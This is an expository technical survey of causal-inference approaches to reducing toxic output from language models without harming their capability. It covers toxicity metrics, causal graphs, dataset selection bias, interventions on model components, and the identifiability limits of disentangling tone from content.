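# Causal-inference approaches to separating toxicity from capability in language models

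## What does it mean to separate toxicity from capability?

Language models are programs that learn to predict text from large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive, so a model that predicts it well can produce insults as readily as grammar, facts and arithmetic. Detoxification is any change to a model, or to the way it generates text, that makes abusive output rarer. Reducing abuse without harming other abilities is hard because the same training sentences and parts of the model contribute to both, and earlier methods often made ordinary text worse. Some researchers have therefore turned to causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, rather than correlations observed without intervening.

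Toxicity here means how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. In practice, it is the score that a trained classifier or a group of annotators gives the text. Content is what a text says apart from its toxicity, including its topic, claims, and the people and groups it mentions. Capability is a model's performance on tasks that do not require toxic language, such as arithmetic, factual questions and fluent prediction.

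### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

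*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the design that most of these models share. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Each head adds a weighted sum of the vectors there to the current vector, so an insult early in a sentence can alter a prediction ten words later. Then a feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle of that block are called neurons. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into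 probabilities.

Activations are the values that heads, neurons and layers produce for a particular text. Weights are the matrix entries set by training, and they stay the same from text to text. Because heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to a common running vector, a researcher can switch off or alter one of them and see how the next-token probabilities change. Several of the causal methods depend on such interventions.

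### Measuring toxicity

For most of the past decade, the usual tool for measuring toxicity was Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test of toxicity in language models, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They drew 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation for toxicity. The expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the highest score among the 25. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation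 passes 0.5. For GPT-2, a small early model, the toxicity probability was 0.88 after toxic prompts and still 0.48 after non-toxic ones.

Researchers often run such tests on base models, which have had no safety training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) explains that they do so because these models produce toxic text more readily. But safety training does not eliminate toxic output. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested four instruction-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech. More than 30% of each model's outputs were toxic.

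Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their own judgments and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, the kind of text that matters here. They also interpret the score as a probability, which *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes. The paper argues that a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a half-toxic dataset that resembles no real body of text. It adds that Perspective scores a sentence without its speaker, target or context, and has rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they name an identity.

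Jigsaw also retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts prompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, and the number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored the texts together. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to use it for rescoring.

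Many recent experiments instead use Detoxify, a set of classifiers that anyone can download and keep. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, applies it to continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. Switching to Detoxify changes less than it seems to, because its training data come from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, according to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*. Up to ten annotators labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". According to the card, a comment that contains swearing will probably be classified as toxic whatever its author meant.

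Human raters can take tone into account, but they are slow and expensive, and the work is unpleasant. In *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators rated a sample of 60 generations without knowing which method had produced each one, and agreed on toxicity in 87% of cases. A sample of that size can confirm only large effects.

### Measuring capability

The commonest check is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens it is

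exp( −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) ),

so that a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Two different quantities go by this name in the detoxification literature. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) it is the modified model's perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, which the experimenters keep apart from the toxic prompts so that a gain in safety does not get mixed up with a change on clean text. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) a separate model, LLaMA2-7B, computes the perplexity of what the detoxified model has written, as a measure of fluency. Dull, repetitive text can do well on this second measure, and the same experiments accordingly count distinct words and word sequences too.

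The measured damage to a model depends greatly on the text used to test it. In one experiment from *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), switching off feed-forward components of Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity modestly on RealToxicityPrompts, from 8.92 to 10.90. On ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, perplexity rose from 12.96 to 135.37.

Other checks test what a model can do. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across school and university subjects. Scores on these tests need not track perplexity, since a model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy even when fine-tuning changes how it writes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own rewritten outputs, the share of toxic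 outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% and MMLU accuracy did not drop, but perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44.

### The goal

Write p for the original model and p′ for the modified one, x for a prompt, and T and C for the toxicity and the content of the output. A clean separation would satisfy three conditions:

- Toxic output falls: P′(T = toxic | x) is lower than P(T = toxic | x) wherever the original model produced toxic text.
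- Content stays: P′(C | x) = P(C | x) for every prompt.
- Where the original model produced no toxic text, nothing changes at all: p′(y | x) = p(y | x) for every output y.

The second condition is stricter than it may seem, and simple filtering violates it. Suppose that a model, asked to continue a forum thread, writes about a football match half the time and about a minority group the other half, and that 10% of the football texts and 60% of the texts about the group are toxic. Discard every toxic output and draw again until a clean one appears. Football now makes up 69% of the output and the group 31%. The abuse has gone, and so has much of the discussion of the group. What the goal demands is that the model go on mentioning the group half the time, and do so civilly. (Some content, a threat for instance, may have no civil version, and there the second condition cannot hold exactly.)

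A method can fail by leaving toxicity in place or by removing capability along with the toxicity. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero in GPT-2, but its toxicity probability after harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, since a model can be abusive in ordinary vocabulary. Wang and colleagues added a steering vector, a fixed direction in activation space, to the outputs of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B. When they doubled its usual strength, the Detoxify toxicity score on ParaDetox fell almost to zero, at 0.0109. That score doesn't measure capability, which suffered. Perplexity rose from 13.00 to 29.88, and fluency, graded by another language model on a three-point scale, dropped from 1.47 to 0.45.

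### Three kinds of question about one comment

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The comment "Gender1 people are stupid", where Gender1 stands for the name of a gender, can illustrate all three. It comes from *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) and has a Perspective score of 0.92.

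Association concerns what we observe, such as the share of comments containing the word "Gender1" that are toxic, written P(toxic | word). This share can be high even if the word has no effect on toxicity. Suppose that 60% of comments in hostile threads are toxic and 5% in calm threads, whether or not they contain the word. If 80% of the comments with the word appear in hostile threads, against 20% of those without it, then 49% of the comments with the word are toxic, compared with 16% of the rest. Hostility is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. A classifier or language model trained on such data can learn the correlation and treat the mere mention of a group as abuse.

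If the confounder is recorded, we can remove its influence by calculating the share of toxic comments within each type of thread, then averaging those shares, weighted by how common each type is overall. In the example, this gives 32.5% both with and without the word.

Intervening on a word means setting it from outside, rather than looking for comments that happen to lack it. This cuts the word's link to whatever normally leads people to write it. Pearl writes the resulting probability of toxicity as P(toxic | do(word)). Madhavan and colleagues mask one word at a time, let a second language model propose replacements, and score the results. Replacing "Gender1" lowers the score from 0.92 to an average of 0.88, so the word accounts for 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" lowers the average to 0.05, so "stupid" accounts for 0.87.

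The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean change in an outcome when a treatment is applied rather than withheld. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, write it as the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a patient taking a drug, but a researcher can observe both for a sentence by running two versions of it through a classifier. Madhavan and colleagues average the differences over all sentences in their data that contain the word being studied, so they measure the average effect only where the word already occurs.

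We can score both versions, but we still have to decide what the second version should be. The two texts in a counterfactual pair differ only in toxicity. "Gender1 people are smart" is less toxic than the original, but it also makes the opposite claim, so the two sentences are not a counterfactual pair, and the 0.87 mixes an effect of tone with an effect of content.

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already occurred, such as whether this comment would have been toxic had its writer not used "stupid". For the classifier, the question can again be answered by rescoring the comment. Rescoring does not show what the writer would have done, because somebody angry enough to type "stupid" might have typed "worthless" instead. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines a counterfactual distribution as the distribution of the outcome under do(X = x) among cases whose observed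 value was some other x′. Here those cases are the comments that did contain the insult, which is itself evidence about their writers. Pearl's central point about the three levels is that data from a lower level are not enough by themselves to answer questions at a higher one. Collecting more comments is therefore not enough to learn the effect of replacing a word, nor are replacement experiments enough to learn what this writer would otherwise have said.

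To answer such a question one needs a structural causal model. It begins with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows say which variables directly influence which, and adds an equation and a noise term for every variable. For the comment it could be

- hostility of the thread = its own noise;
- choice of word = f(hostility, the writer's noise);
- toxicity = g(choice of word, hostility, the reader's noise).

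An intervention on the word replaces the second equation with a constant. To compute a counterfactual, we first infer the noise terms from the actual comment, then change the equation and recompute with the same noise.

With a language model, it is possible to generate what a particular sentence would have been if the model had been different. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, rewrite the sampling step so that a random number from a Gumbel distribution is added to each candidate token's score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. The output probabilities stay the same as in the original model, but the random numbers are now the only source of randomness. One can then infer these numbers from a sentence, alter the model, and run it again with the same numbers to get the counterfactual version of that sentence. Sampling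 afresh from the altered model would give an unrelated sentence. The counterfactual depends on the choice of noise, because two structural models can agree on every intervention and still disagree on counterfactuals. It is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

### Five causal routes

The causal methods differ mainly in where they intervene. Some train a model for counterfactual invariance, which means that its output stays the same when an intervention changes one attribute of its input. They do this by adding a term to the training objective or by rewriting training texts. Word-level methods estimate treatment effects like those above and use them to penalise the model. Causal mediation analysis identifies mediators, the variables on the path from a cause to its effect. Here, these are neurons, heads or layers between a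 prompt and a toxic output. Wang and colleagues instead choose heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the outcome would occur if a feature were present and would not occur if it were absent. The main alternative is vector arithmetic, which uses no causal model and instead adds or subtracts steering vectors or differences between fine-tuned and original weights.

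| Route | Target of the intervention | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Training for counterfactual invariance | Training objective | Texts with toxicity labels, and an assumed causal graph |
| Training on counterfactual rewrites | Training text | Counterfactual pairs, from human writers or a language model |
| Word-level treatment effects | Single words | A toxicity classifier, a model that proposes replacement words, and a corpus of comments |
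| Causal mediation analysis | Model components (neurons, heads, layers) | Contrasting prompts, access to activations, and a measure of toxic output |
| Causal criteria for representations | Learned representation | Toxic and non-toxic versions of the same sentences, with the activations they produce |

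## Which causal graph produces toxic text?

Causal methods assume different causal graphs, and a method that assumes the wrong one can remove the wrong thing. We can rarely tell which graph is right by counting comments, because very different processes can produce the same counts.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 toxic comments, 800 of them about politics, and 1,000 non-toxic comments, 300 of them about politics. Then 73% of the political comments are toxic (800 of 1,100), compared with 22% of the others (200 of 900). These percentages alone don't establish whether a comment would have been less toxic on another topic. That depends on where the comments came from, who labelled them and how they got into the collection.

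### Text first or label first

Two of the graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow:

- Text causes label: topic → text → label
- Label causes text: label → text ← topic

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, choose between such graphs by asking which variable existed first. When annotators rate a finished comment, the text causes the label. Editing the comment and asking them again may change the rating, but changing the recorded rating doesn't change the comment. When a writer is instructed to write something toxic, the instruction is the label and causes the text. The direction can also vary within the same task. If writers declare their intent before writing, the intent causes the text, but if other people guess the intent afterwards, the text causes the recorded intent.

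Most toxicity labels come from annotators, so Feder and colleagues treat the label in content moderation as an effect of the text. In synthetic data, the label is often a cause of the text instead. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Vicuna-13B, write toxic and non-toxic paraphrases of the same seed sentences, so each label came before its sentence.

The causal direction also affects what a researcher can learn from unlabelled text. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that the process producing a cause carries no information about the process turning it into an effect. If so, unrated comments contain no information about how annotators would rate them, and adding them to the training data should not help. Unlabelled text might help where the label causes the text. Their review of more than 100 published results on training with unlabelled data fits this pattern.

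*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) adds to both graphs an attribute that a predictor should ignore, such as the topic. In the graph where text causes the label, it divides the text into three parts. The first is not affected by the topic, the second is affected by the topic but does not affect the label, and the third is affected by the topic and also affects the label. In an angry political comment, "damn" might belong to the first part, "senate" to the second, and a politician's insulting nickname to the third. The theory requires that such a division exists, but no one has to sort the words into these parts.

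Topic and label can correlate because of a confounder. Veitch and colleagues add a second possibility, selection, in which a case enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both topic and label. Their example is a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the collection even if they don't among films in general.

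If the text causes the label, a confounder of topic and label must affect the label other than through the text. The forum would be such a confounder if each forum's own moderators labelled its comments and the political forum's moderators were stricter. Assigning comments to annotators at random, without naming the forum, prevents this. Feder and colleagues add that even researchers who assign texts to readers at random must assume that the readers' traits, such as their politics or tastes, do not confound the result.

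Word-level methods replace the annotator with a classifier. The classifier receives only the sentence, so hidden variables can affect its score only through the words. But these methods then measure a word's effect on the classifier's score, which reflects the classifier's errors. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, acknowledge that detectors such as HateBERT overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minorities, and that their own causal scores reduce this bias but don't eliminate it.

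When the label causes the text, confounding enters through the instructions. If a researcher asks for toxic sentences about politics and polite ones about gardening, toxicity is correlated with topic. A subtler correlation arises from conditioning on a phrase that depends on both label and topic. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, so among reviews that mention him, the film's genre helps predict its rating. They prove that the two graphs require different training penalties. A penalty meant for the other graph may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.

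### Hidden causes behind the words

Neither diagram says why a comment has the topic and tone that it has. A third graph adds the circumstances of writing:

- forum, author and intent → topic → words
- forum, author and intent → tone → words
- words → label

With the forum as the only hidden cause, this graph can produce the 2,000 comments exactly:

| Forum | Comments | Toxic | Political | Toxic and political |
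|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,200 | 900 | 1,060 | 795 |
| Calm | 800 | 100 | 40 | 5 |

In the hostile forum, 75% of the political comments (795 of 1,060) and 75% of the others (105 of 140) are toxic. In the calm forum, the share is 12.5% for both. Adjusting for the forum, as for hostile threads earlier, gives 50% whatever the topic. By construction, changing the topic has no effect on toxicity, so the gap between 73% and 22% comes entirely from the forum. Veitch and colleagues warn that if their diagrams omit a common cause of the attribute and the text, as in this kind of case, passing their statistical test no longer shows that the attribute has no influence on the prediction.

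Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, give a graph of this type for generating text. The attribute a (here, toxicity) influences the text x, and a hidden variable z influences both. A fourth variable, c, is a measurable trace of z, such as the name of the forum, which the researcher may know for only a few texts. An ordinary model asked for text with attribute a samples from

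P(x | a) = Σ P(x | a, z) P(z | a),

where the sum runs over the values of z. Intervening on the attribute cuts the arrow from z to a, which gives

P(x | do(a)) = Σ P(x | a, z) P(z).

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden variable. In the example, 70% of non-toxic comments come from the calm forum, so a model that imitates non-toxic comments will write about politics only 30% of the time, losing content just as simple filtering does. Under the intervention, the forums keep their original weights of 60% and 40%. If the graph is right, politics then makes up 0.6 × 88.3% + 0.4 × 5% = 55% of the output, the same as in the whole collection.

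Hu and Li tested the method on Yelp reviews, with sentiment as the attribute and the type of business as the hidden cause. They chose the training data so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative, and revealed the business type for less than 2% of them. An ordinary model produced the requested sentiment 79.1% of the time. According to a second classifier, business type matched sentiment in 78.7% of its outputs, where 50% would mean no link. The causal model produced the requested sentiment 96.3% of the time, and the match fell to 59.8%, so the link was much weaker but still present. When they left out the training terms meant to keep z the same whatever the sentiment, the match rose to 89.2%, worse than the ordinary model.

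They treat rewriting a sentence as a counterfactual, changing the attribute while keeping the z inferred from the original. On the skewed reviews, 77.0% of the new sentences had the requested sentiment, but their overlap with the originals was only 42.3 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 100. Two earlier methods scored about 80, largely because they often returned the sentence unchanged. Low overlap can come from legitimate rewording, but it can also mean that z missed some of the content, in which case holding z fixed does not preserve that content.

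Feder and colleagues list three conditions for calculating an effect from observed data, and all three are hard to meet for toxicity. The first, ignorability, requires that among texts with the same recorded causes, nothing unrecorded influences both variables. No dataset records everything about a forum's mood or an author's intent. The second, positivity, requires that both values of the treatment be possible under every combination of recorded causes. The calm forum meets this condition with only 40 political comments, but a forum devoted entirely to politics would not meet it. Feder and colleagues consider positivity unlikely whenever the confounder is text itself, because texts have so many features that almost no text has a close match. The third, consistency, requires a treatment to mean one thing, but "toxic" covers swearing, slurs and threats, which may have different effects.

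Researchers also disagree about which arrows the hidden causes have. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) and *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) both use graphs in which the platform influences whom a post targets, while the core features of hate stay the same across platforms. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the environment, including moderation policy, demographics and politics, influences the label and all the hidden features of the post except the writer's true motivation. This exception is convenient because it guarantees a stable feature for a detector to find, but it is doubtful where forums attract hostile people or make them hostile, as the forum in the running example might.

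### How comments get into a dataset

Selection can produce the same 2,000 comments without a hostile forum. Suppose that on a single platform, 30% of toxic comments and 30% of non-toxic comments are political. A researcher draws 1,000 non-toxic comments at random, and about 300 are political. Toxic comments are rare, so the researcher uses political search terms to find 1,000 of them, and 800 are political. The counts match the earlier ones, so again 73% of the political comments and 22% of the others are toxic.

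Adjusting for the forum would not help here. The researcher would need to weight each comment by the inverse of its probability of being collected, and researchers who use keyword searches seldom know those probabilities. Weighting also cannot account for comments that had no chance of being collected.

Searches like this are common because random samples contain so little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. They examined six datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. Waseem and Hovy built one popular set by searching Twitter for terms likely to accompany abuse, and collected many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on that set and ran it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged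 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Authors can distort a dataset too. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the set and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising their style.

A milder method is to start from a random sample and add comments from people with a history of abuse. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied a set of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, whose creators had added comments by blocked users. Topics specific to Wikipedia, such as page edits and copyright, made up 58% of the normal comments and 18% of the toxic ones. These topics are therefore associated with polite comments, the reverse of the running example.

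We cannot tell from these shares alone whether editors are polite because of the subject, because of who they are, or because the blocked users wrote about other things. But Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko showed that a classifier can work without the correlation. When they removed every comment on the Wikipedia-specific topics, 54% of the data, accuracy on Wikipedia stayed the same and the classifier became better at recognising both toxic and normal tweets.

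### The model's own computation

With people, a researcher has to guess at the graph. With a language model whose weights are available, the graph is known:

- prompt → activations, layer by layer → next-token probabilities → next token
- random number → next token

Each arrow in the graph stands for a calculation that a researcher can inspect and repeat. When the researcher overwrites an activation, no hidden common cause can confound the result, because the output depends only on the prompt, the weights and the random numbers.

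This graph can differ from the graph of the writers, even for the same comments. A language model could learn the proportions of the 2,000 comments perfectly but receive no information about the forum. If its prompt opened on politics, the continuation would most resemble a comment from the hostile forum, and the model would produce a toxic one 73% of the time, compared with 22% if the prompt opened on another subject. Topic had no effect on toxicity among the writers, but it has an effect of about 50 percentage points in the model, because training has turned a correlation between topic and toxicity into a mechanism. Naming the hostile forum in the prompt would remove the effect, with 75% toxic output on either topic. An experiment that traces a path from political words to toxic output may therefore describe the model correctly without explaining why people write abuse.

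Confounding returns when a researcher records activations without changing them, because the heads all respond to the same prompt and so vary together. Wang and colleagues treat the prompt's topic, meaning and style as a hidden common cause of the heads' outputs. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses those outputs into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them, and use the 32 numbers as a stand-in for the hidden cause. They do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure, and they warn that the heads they select may be the wrong ones if the autoencoder misses a confounder.

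Their selection criterion also comes from a different graph. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, developed it for cases where an object causes its label, such as an image that an annotator has to name. They assume no confounder between the two because the annotator sees only the image. Intervening on a feature then means changing the image until the feature appears or disappears. An attention head fits this graph poorly because its activation on a labelled sentence does not cause the label. The sentence causes both. A high score may therefore identify heads that respond to toxic text when the model reads it, which are not necessarily the heads that produce such text. The only way to tell is to change the heads and see what the model writes, so Wang and colleagues' steering and masking experiments are better evidence than the scores.

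Selection matters in this graph too, because researchers choose the prompts. If every toxic prompt in an experiment is political and every harmless one is about cooking, a neuron that handles politics will look like a toxicity neuron. Interventions do not solve this problem, because they show what a component does on the chosen prompts but not which difference between the prompts it responds to.

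### When the claim is the insult

All these graphs help with detoxification only if toxicity and content are separate variables. This assumption is plausible for "this plan is damn stupid". The writer could say instead that the plan is badly thought out, and readers would still learn that the writer thinks it is a poor plan.

Wiegand and colleagues quote a tweet in which a man says, in effect, that he has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman. They give it as an example of implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or jokes instead of abusive words. The tweet contains no rude words, and changing its tone would not make it non-toxic, because the claim itself is insulting. With this content held fixed, P(non-toxic | content) is zero, so positivity fails and no text could satisfy an instruction to make the comment civil while keeping its meaning.

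Feder and colleagues describe a harmless version of the problem. Converting a text from American to British English certainly changes "colors" to "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the text's meaning is an effect of where it was written. Rewriting a toxic comment raises the same question about its claims. A proper counterfactual changes the claims that are effects of the toxicity and keeps those that have other causes.

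It is hard to say how often this happens. Wiegand and colleagues measured the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive terms. It was 76.9% in a collection from Wikipedia, 44.4% in Waseem and Hovy's tweets and 32.7% in a collection from Facebook. These figures are only a rough guide, because the remaining posts include sarcasm and insults missing from the lexicon, and a post full of swearwords can also make a hateful claim.

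Collections of toxic sentences with polite rewrites tend to exclude the difficult cases. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) covers vulgar and profane language but leaves out deep insults and hatred of individuals or groups. Even with these exclusions, it has 3,521 toxic sentences in German and only 1,103 detoxified ones. The detoxified totals for all five languages are at or just above 1,000, which suggests that the annotators were working towards a target, so the difference does not measure how many sentences resisted rewriting. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) uses a language model to do the rewriting. The researchers discarded texts that the model kept refusing to rewrite, on the grounds that these might be meaningless or impossible to detoxify, although some refusals may only reflect an overcautious model. Both collections therefore select for sentences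 whose tone can be separated from their content, so experiments on such pairs will make the separation look easier than it is for toxic text in general.

### What each method assumes

Every method below needs tone and content to be separable, and each adds assumptions of its own.

| Method | Graph assumed | What must be unconfounded | What breaks if the graph is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for counterfactual invariance | Text causes label, or label causes text; the researcher has to choose | The attribute and the text, which may share no omitted cause | The penalty leaves the dependence in place or discards useful information |
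| Training on counterfactual rewrites | Label causes text, with content held fixed | The change of tone and any other change the rewriter makes | The model learns to avoid certain claims or topics as well as abuse |
| Generation with a hidden common cause | Forum, author or topic influences both attribute and text | The attribute and the text, once the hidden cause is held fixed | Making the text civil also changes its subject |
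| Word-level treatment effects | Text causes the classifier's score | The word and the score, given the rest of the sentence; replacing only that word ensures this | The classifier's bias, or a change of meaning, passes for the toxicity of a word |
| Causal mediation analysis | The model's own computation | The component and the output, which intervention ensures; the contrasting prompts must also differ only in toxicity | A component that handles a topic passes for one that produces toxicity |
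| Selecting heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency | Activations cause the label, and hidden features of the prompt influence the activations | Each head's activation and the label, given the estimated hidden features | The chosen heads respond to toxic text but do not produce it |

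## Can toxicity be told apart from content without labels?

Even when toxicity and content are separate variables, as in the comment about the damn stupid plan, researchers still have to find out which features of a text belong to each. Labels identify these features directly, but they are expensive and often biased. Mathematically, a model cannot discover the two variables from ordinary text, however much it reads, unless the researcher adds assumptions, paired texts or some form of label.

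### Identifiability

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. An ordinary coin meets this definition because its only parameter is the probability of heads, which enough tosses reveal. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 2 and standard deviation of 4. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation algorithm can tell these settings apart, because the model gives them the same distribution of observations.

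A learner might measure toxicity on an unfamiliar scale or store it in its second coordinate instead of its first, but these ambiguities are harmless. Ambiguity is harmful when each coordinate mixes toxicity with content.

### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Let z1 be the toxicity of a text and z2 its content, reduced here to a single number that runs from football (negative) to politics (positive). Both are standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. A one-to-one function g turns them into a text, and the learner sees only the text. Instead of z1 and z2, it may recover

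u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2,

which are the true factors turned by 45 degrees. The probability density of two independent standard normals depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves distances alone. So u1 and u2 are independent standard normals too. If the learner's generator turns them back before applying g, it produces exactly the same texts with exactly the same probabilities, and no measure of fit can favour the true factors.

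Now the researcher takes u1 for toxicity and sets it to zero. Turning back gives

z1′ = (z1 − z2)/2 and z2′ = (z2 − z1)/2.

z1′ and z2′ each have a variance of one half, so the edit removes only half of the variation in toxicity and also removes half of the variation in content. Because z1′ = −z2′, the two are perfectly anti-correlated, which means that the topic of a text determines its tone after the edit.

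| Text | Toxicity and content before | u1 and u2 | Toxicity and content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about politics | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Toxic, topic in between | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 | 1, −1 |
| Toxic, about football | 2, −2 | 0, −2.83 | 2, −2 |
| Average tone, about politics | 0, 2 | 1.41, 1.41 | −1, 1 |

The toxic comment about politics loses both its abuse and its topic, while the toxic comment about football is unchanged. The share of texts with a toxicity above 1 still falls from 15.9% to 7.9%, which would look like a success on a benchmark that measured only toxicity.

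If the rotation is by some other angle θ, the same edit leaves sin²θ of the variance of toxicity and cos²θ of the variance of content. At 10 degrees, it leaves 3% of the toxicity variance and 97% of the content variance, which would be good enough for most purposes. But the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the angle is 10, 45 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the edit deletes the content and keeps all the toxicity.

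### Beyond the normal distribution

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that it works if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, because a rotation of the sources then leaves a visible trace in the data. The normal distribution is so symmetrical that it hides this trace, but real factors may not be normally distributed.

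However, sentences are not linear mixtures of tone and topic, and the guarantee does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises. From any two variables, one can compute a new variable that is independent of the first. For example, if we have each comment's length and an anger score, we can replace the score with the comment's anger percentile among comments of the same length. The percentile is independent of length, and the two together still determine the original pair. A learner looking for independent factors could therefore return length, or any other measured quantity, as one of them.

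*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions mix the factors completely but preserve their joint distribution. Complete mixing means that a change in any one input changes every output. For example, one can convert each of several uniform variables to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. Each such function gives a second model that generates the same texts from mixed factors. A representation that separates the factors of one model must mix those of the other, and a learner given only texts cannot identify the true model.

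The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes this but notes that the impossibility holds even with infinite data. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods exploit such structure in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starting points per setting. The settings and the starting point mattered more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels.

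The theorem also assumes independent factors, and toxicity and topic are usually correlated, as in the 2,000 comments described earlier. This makes things worse for a method that insists on independent coordinates, since the variables it ought to find do not qualify. (Wang and colleagues' autoencoder is open to the same ambiguity, though adjusting for a confounder requires only that its 32 numbers capture the confounder jointly.)

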